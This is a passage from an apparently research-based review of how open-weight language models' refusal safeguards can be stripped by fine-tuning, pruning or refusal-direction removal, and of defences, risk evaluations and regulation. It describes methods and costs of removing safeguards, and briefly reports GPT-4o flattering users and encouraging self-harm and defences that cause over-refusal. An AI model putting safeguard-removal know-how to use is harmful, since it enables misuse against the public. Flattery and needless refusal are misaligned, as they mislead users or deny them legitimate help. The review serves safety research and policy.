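Suppose the evaluator calls the safeguards durable if no version within the limit scores above 0.5. The safeguards pass with a limit of 10%, which includes only version A, but fail with a limit of 20%, which also includes version B. With no limit, the worst score is 0.90, but it comes from a version that may be too damaged to help anyone. The result also depends on whether the limit is relative or in percentage points. Version B lost six points, so a limit of ten percentage points would include it, but a relative limit of 10% excludes it.

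No single limit is obviously right. Version B has lost some general ability but could still be dangerous, so an evaluator should report the worst score at more than one limit.

### TamperBench

Researchers had tested earlier defences with different prompts, scorers and capability tests, so the results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same tests to every model. They tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights each. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened against attacks.

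The tests covered nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal representations while it ran. For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 configurations and reported the most harmful version whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen by no more than 10% relative to the same model before tampering.

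Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller experiments with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so the weakness also appears in larger models. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage, but it still raised the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.35.

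The capability limit affected the results. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after one kind of fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

A high score after tampering does not always mean that a model lost strong safeguards. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering. The instruction-tuned Llama models scored higher after tampering than their pretrained versions. Both groups refused about equally often, so the instruction-tuned models apparently scored higher because they wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models scored lower than the pretrained ones. These comparisons therefore do not show whether post-training in general makes tampering easier.

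TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering, but not pruning or removing the refusal direction. It measures general ability with a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. At 45% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.1 points and a relative drop of 10% is only 4.5 points, so chance could move some versions across the 10% limit. The sample is still a reasonable guide to broader damage. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores on four other ability tests also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

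The scorer also affected the results. With a second version of the StrongREJECT scorer, the average for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious tampering was 0.76 instead of 0.85. The main conclusion is the same with both versions, but small differences between defences may depend on which version is used.

### Training against simulated tampering

One way to make refusal more durable is to simulate tampering during safety training. The program takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy towards harmful answers, and then adjusts the original so that the same tampering would do less damage. If *θ* is the model's weights and *T*(*θ*) is the weights after simulated tampering, training looks for weights that minimise

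harm(*T*(*θ*)) + *λ* × error(*θ*).

The second term measures errors on ordinary tasks, and *λ* sets how much they count. Without it, the program could make a model safe by making it useless. The weakness of the approach is that *T* covers only the kinds of tampering the developer thought to simulate.

The best-known method of this kind is TAR. In TamperBench, the worst-case harmfulness of the model released by TAR's developers was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before tampering, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers that weren't in the required format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%. TAR's developers also reported a drop in MMLU accuracy, from 67.3% to 54.7%. A capability limit that starts from the defended model does not count this loss, so an evaluator also has to compare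 the defended model with the undefended one.

Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR themselves to three models. It lowered average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

Such defences can work better against weaker attacks. In a test with much less harmful training, and with settings tuned for it, a method called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, every model protected by Booster or a version of TAR scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone deliberately trying to remove the safeguards.

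### Other ways to protect refusal

A developer can also remove a model's refusal direction from its activations during training while still training it to refuse, so that it has to learn other ways to refuse. ReFAT and Deep Refusal are both based on this idea. In TamperBench, ReFAT did not make Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly less harmful after tampering. The benchmark's nine kinds of tampering did not include removing the refusal direction, which is what ReFAT simulates, so this result tests how far its protection extends to other kinds.

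If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, another remedy is to extend it further into the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes training a model to return to a refusal after it has begun to comply. In the earlier example, suppose this training raised the chance of returning to a refusal from 5% to 80%. If fine-tuning then lowered the share of replies that open with a refusal to 50%, the model would still refuse 90% of requests. This assumes that fine-tuning does not weaken the model's ability to return to a refusal, which a durability test would have to check. TamperBench did not include this defence.

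Circuit breaker training keeps the model's internal activations for harmless text close to their original values and moves those for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the originals. For example, it might change the activation (3, 4) to (4, −3), which has a dot product of zero with the original. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern they would use to produce the harmful answer.

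O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers suppressed knowledge related to biological threats about as well as the best alternatives they tested, but the effect faded quickly even under harmless fine-tuning. In TamperBench, the model defended with CRL, which builds on circuit breakers, had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85.

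Outside researchers have defeated several published defences, including some designed to resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, the most durable post-training defences withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, far fewer than developers often report.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Refusal may be easy to remove because it depends on a small part of the network, as the pruning experiments suggest. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to spread it across more of the network. They identify the neurons that matter most for refusal. During fine-tuning, they gradually switch these neurons off, starting with the most important, and train the rest of the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. At the end they switch the neurons back on, so the model should have both its old means of refusing and some new ones.

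They tested the method on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The table compares it with two other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second and third columns give StrongREJECT scores, and the jailbreak column gives the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over ten ways of rephrasing them.

| Defence | Two kinds of pruning | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
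|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.75 | 48.3% | 5% |
| Deep Refusal | 0.25, 0.06 | 0.07 | 21.8% | 48% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.16, 0.79 | 0.24 | 16.1% | 4% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.11, 0.03 | 0.05 | 17.8% | 1% |

Circuit breakers withstood one kind of pruning well but barely withstood the other, so an evaluator who tested only one kind could have reached the wrong conclusion. Deep Refusal also protected against removal of the refusal direction, as intended, but the model refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

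The gains from Addition by Subtraction varied between models. After removal of the refusal direction, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still scored 0.30 with the defence, compared with 0.57 without it. General abilities changed little, with MMLU scores changing by −3.2 to +0.7 points. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points in all four models, whereas they fell when researchers removed the refusal direction.

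A control experiment with Gemma-2-2B supports the idea that switching off neurons linked to refusal during fine-tuning helps protect a model against pruning. Without any defence, the model had a harmfulness score of 0.71 after one kind of pruning. The method's fine-tuning lowered this to 0.52 with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and 0.23 with the refusal neurons switched off. The protection also mostly held when the researchers tripled the number of pruning rounds, with scores of 0.25 to 0.39 across the four models.

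However, these are the developers' own tests, and they explicitly leave out adversarial fine-tuning, the main threat in TamperBench. The developers measured over-refusal on only 100 harmless XSTest prompts, using keyword matching. They had trained their model on the other 150 harmless prompts, and the training data for circuit breakers included all of them. Both methods may therefore refuse unfamiliar harmless requests more often.

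### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The defences so far mostly try to stop a model from using what it knows. Barez and colleagues describe an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. If so, later fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to train it in.

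O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. Another used a classifier to restore some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

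The researchers tested what the models knew with questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure because always picking the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

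The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison did.

A second experiment shows more clearly how suppressed knowledge differs from missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology questions. Models with circuit breakers soon began to answer those questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the answers, so those models must have kept the knowledge behind their circuit breakers. An evaluator can run the same test on any model whose developer says it has lost dangerous knowledge.

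Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Adding circuit breakers reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood every test. The practical risk depends on how much the model adds to what the document says, since a person who can find the right document could also read it.

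Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without such facts. This explanation is speculative but fits the results so far. Even for technical knowledge, success may depend on the details of the filtering, since Casper and colleagues report that one attempt for gpt-oss was ineffective.

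O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the last stage of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### The cost of teaching a filtered model

A model can relearn missing knowledge, so the useful measure is how much training that takes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for harmful knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical tokens within them. They then measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered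 one.

For the largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes, comparison defences and measures of recovery.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed was poor at distinguishing medical questions from others and refused many ordinary requests too. Filtering and refusal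 training can work together, but this depends on how the developer filters.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also train the model to make some of those documents less likely. For a model with about one billion weights, restoring its ability to predict medical text then took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.15 million after RMU. That is about 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. The method also harmed the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

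*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money it takes to undo data filtering. The models it studied process sequences of amino acids instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins but had little effect on predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 in processor time. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a greater obstacle for much larger models. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

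Maiwald and colleagues also estimate, but did not test, that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computation for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. Suitable data is easy to get for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could be much harder to get for biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless documents and questions in their experiments came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and that dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. Nobody yet knows how good such a collection would have to be to restore the missing knowledge.

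## Using the evidence in decisions about open weights

A company that offers a closed model can withdraw it if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, in the same way. According to Casper and colleagues, people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but anyone with a copy could keep using it, modify it and pass it on.

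Before release, the developer therefore has to judge what modified versions of the model could do, including versions nobody has made yet. The developer can supply filters that block harmful requests and answers, but users who run the model themselves can switch those filters off.

### From capability to added risk

A developer can start by asking whether the model could help someone do serious harm if it never refused. If it could, the decision depends on how well the safeguards survive modification, which matters much less for a model that couldn't. A dangerous model might be safe to release if its safeguards withstood every change that users had the resources to make, but none of the models in TamperBench came close to that. For now, a careful developer should assume that some users will remove the refusals, and ask how much the model would then add to what people can already get elsewhere.

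Suppose a test measures how well a model helps with a dangerous task, and experts consider a score of 70% a serious threat. The scores below are invented.

| Version | New model | Best open model already available |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5% | 15% |
| With refusals removed | 60% | 55% |

The new model looks safer as released only because it refuses more often. Without refusals, it is slightly more capable than the older model. This five-point difference is its added risk, often called marginal risk. A developer who compared the modified new model with the unmodified older one would get a 45-point difference and greatly overstate the added risk.

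One release can be justified because it adds little risk, but that reasoning doesn't justify a long series of releases. If the next two models each add five percentage points, the second brings the total to 70%, although no single developer made much difference. Each developer therefore has to consider the total as well as the increase.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The researchers wanted to know whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach what OpenAI calls High capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars,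 but without the ability to train an equivalent model from scratch.

The researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity. They compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below that level too.

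One of the biology tests shows why a refusal is poor evidence of what a model can do. The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the researchers' approximate expert baseline of 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill.

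The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped to run four more tests. On these, the model scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning for cybersecurity made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every version scored below o3 on security puzzles from professional competitions. No model, including o3, completed any simulated network attack without hints.

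OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

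The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models in the same way. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was: the training sets were fairly small, the software tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small steps.

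### What METR could check

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method at OpenAI's request. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an early draft that OpenAI considered confidential. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table lists eight.

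Some of METR's recommendations dealt with familiar measurement problems. For example, METR asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability, and to train the model on material closer to the protocol test. METR thinks OpenAI carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious gap, because the reassuring result depends on the claim that o3 was below the threshold. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the protocol test. Without the thresholds, readers cannot check whether o3, which the modified gpt-oss roughly matched, was safely below High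 capability.

METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its review left out adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that extensively retrains the model and then publishes its own version. The test is still much better evidence than a refusal rate for the original model, but its comparison with other models dates from August 2025, so it can't show what a new release would add to the stronger models available in late 2026.

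### Few published tests

At least one developer, Thinking Machines, reported a similar test in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The aim, according to the *Inkling Model Card*, was to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The modified models gave no more help than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing the originals was unlikely to add material risk.

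*A Safe Path to Open Weights* is a useful precedent but weaker evidence than the gpt-oss study. It gives no scores for the modified models, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was. It also describes training the models to comply, but not training them to get better at dangerous tasks, which Wallace and colleagues did. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked at weapons and cybersecurity.

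Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. They counted how many reported each kind of protection.

| Protection | Families that reported it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
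| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to identify copies or trace their origin | 0 of 10 |

A developer may have done some of these things without reporting them, and the survey did not assess how well they worked. But someone deciding whether to use a model can't rely on a test that its developer never published.

Published claims about durability also need outside confirmation. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while Casper and colleagues give a figure of several hundred steps for outside tests. Part of this apparent gap may come from the difference in units, because one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples.

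For a release decision, the time and money an attack requires matter more than the number of steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### The case for open weights

Open weights have helped researchers discover how fragile safeguards are. Thinking Machines points out that the findings about the refusal direction and the first few tokens of a reply came from experiments on open-weight models. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot run these experiments or check many of the developer's claims about how the model works.

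Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe several other benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so a hospital, for example, does not have to send patient records to another company. Small firms can build products without first paying to train a model, which helps them compete with the largest developers. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer did not design for them.

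Open weights also let users correct over-refusal. A security analyst whose closed model keeps refusing to explain malicious code can only reword the request or find another provider, whereas someone with the weights can change the model. However, the usual ways of suppressing refusal also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, unless the user trains it to distinguish them from legitimate ones.

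Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, makes this argument and adds that criminals can breach closed models too. It concedes that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed the letter, including Nvidia and Amazon, and interprets it as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open weights. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, so their support is not independent evidence. The argument is still plausible, but it depends on whether defenders can find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

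In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models and had to rely partly on research into open-source software. Any estimate of the benefits is therefore uncertain, as are the estimates of added risk.

### Deciding how much to release

According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government published in February, says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. The report also warns that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, and describes training models to resist tampering as promising but hard to do reliably.

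Tse and colleagues published their own framework in November 2026. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in how others judge them. They recommend setting lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's provider can monitor and block users. They also recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced adversary could make it do, because once such an adversary publishes a modified version, people with little skill can use it too.

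The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | The developer's judgement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Release the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with additional protections | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for unacceptable harm | Suspend release and re-evaluate |

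The green zone is a demanding standard because it covers the versions users might make as well as the original. The framework has no numerical boundary between zones. It relies on an overall judgement of the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which they might use it and society's ability to cope. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers will disagree.

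For a model in the yellow zone, a developer might first give access to vetted security experts, then let the public use the model through a monitored service, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. Z.AI followed a similar sequence for a model in August 2026. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. This gives customers much of the flexibility of open weights, while the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access.

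Staging gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer learn from early use. But monitoring stops when the developer publishes the weights, and misuse may change once nobody is watching. Each stage also has to end with a real decision about whether to proceed. If the developer has promised to publish the weights on a fixed date whatever it finds, the earlier stages can do little to prevent a bad release.

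Özcan and colleagues point out that a company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose common standards under which developers open a model only after showing that its risks are manageable. Without such standards, the least cautious developer determines what is already available, and that makes the next release look less risky by comparison.

### Modified models on Hugging Face

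Most people who want a model without refusals do not have to modify one themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reported that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The figure shows how common such models are but does not measure how dangerous they are. Anyone can add a tag, several entries may be versions of the same model, and some edited models may give poor answers.

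Some of the original models are capable enough to cause concern. Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which a leading open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. When the testers removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every request in a separate set of harmful prompts. The two results are more worrying together than alone, but they come from different tests and do not show how well the unrestricted version would perform in a real attack.

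Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is less clear about a model whose publisher has only removed its refusals. A customer might want such a model for fiction, medical questions or security research, but the same file could help a criminal. In early October, Hugging Face removed one model that its publisher had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions remained, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

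Experts disagree about what the platform should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but argues that free, large-scale distribution makes misuse easier. The developer of one removal tool replies that an edited model simply answers questions, which does not make its users malicious. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how removal works, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

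A rule based on a publisher's description would be easy to apply but easy to evade, because the publisher can change the description without changing the model. Basing the rule on tests would be fairer but expensive. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that nobody yet has a practical way to evaluate thousands of models. Even a strict platform could not recall copies people have already downloaded, so its decisions mainly affect how easily new users can find a modified model.

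### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the original developer. If the model could cause harm on a very large scale, the provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, even if the weights are open. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

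The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a rough test under which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Removing a refusal direction takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes an abliterated model would usually not become its provider under this test, even though the change may matter more for safety than months of harmless fine-tuning. The test is only indicative, so regulators could still decide that a modification that used little computation had significantly increased the risk.

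Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models, and Congress has not passed one since. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a system for reviewing models before release, but developers can choose whether to take part. Prosecutors can still charge someone who uses a modified model to break into a computer. It is much less clear whether the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards or the platform that hosted the modified model would also be responsible.

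Licences fill only part of this gap. A developer can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. Tse and colleagues add that these restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

To apply any rule about responsibility, investigators must also establish which model a copy came from and who changed it. Developers can build a hidden signal, or watermark, into a model's weights or its output, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, pruning or quantization. Other methods infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of known models. These methods can test one pair of models with little computation, but they do not yet work across a platform with millions of files, or reliably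 identify a model made by merging several others.
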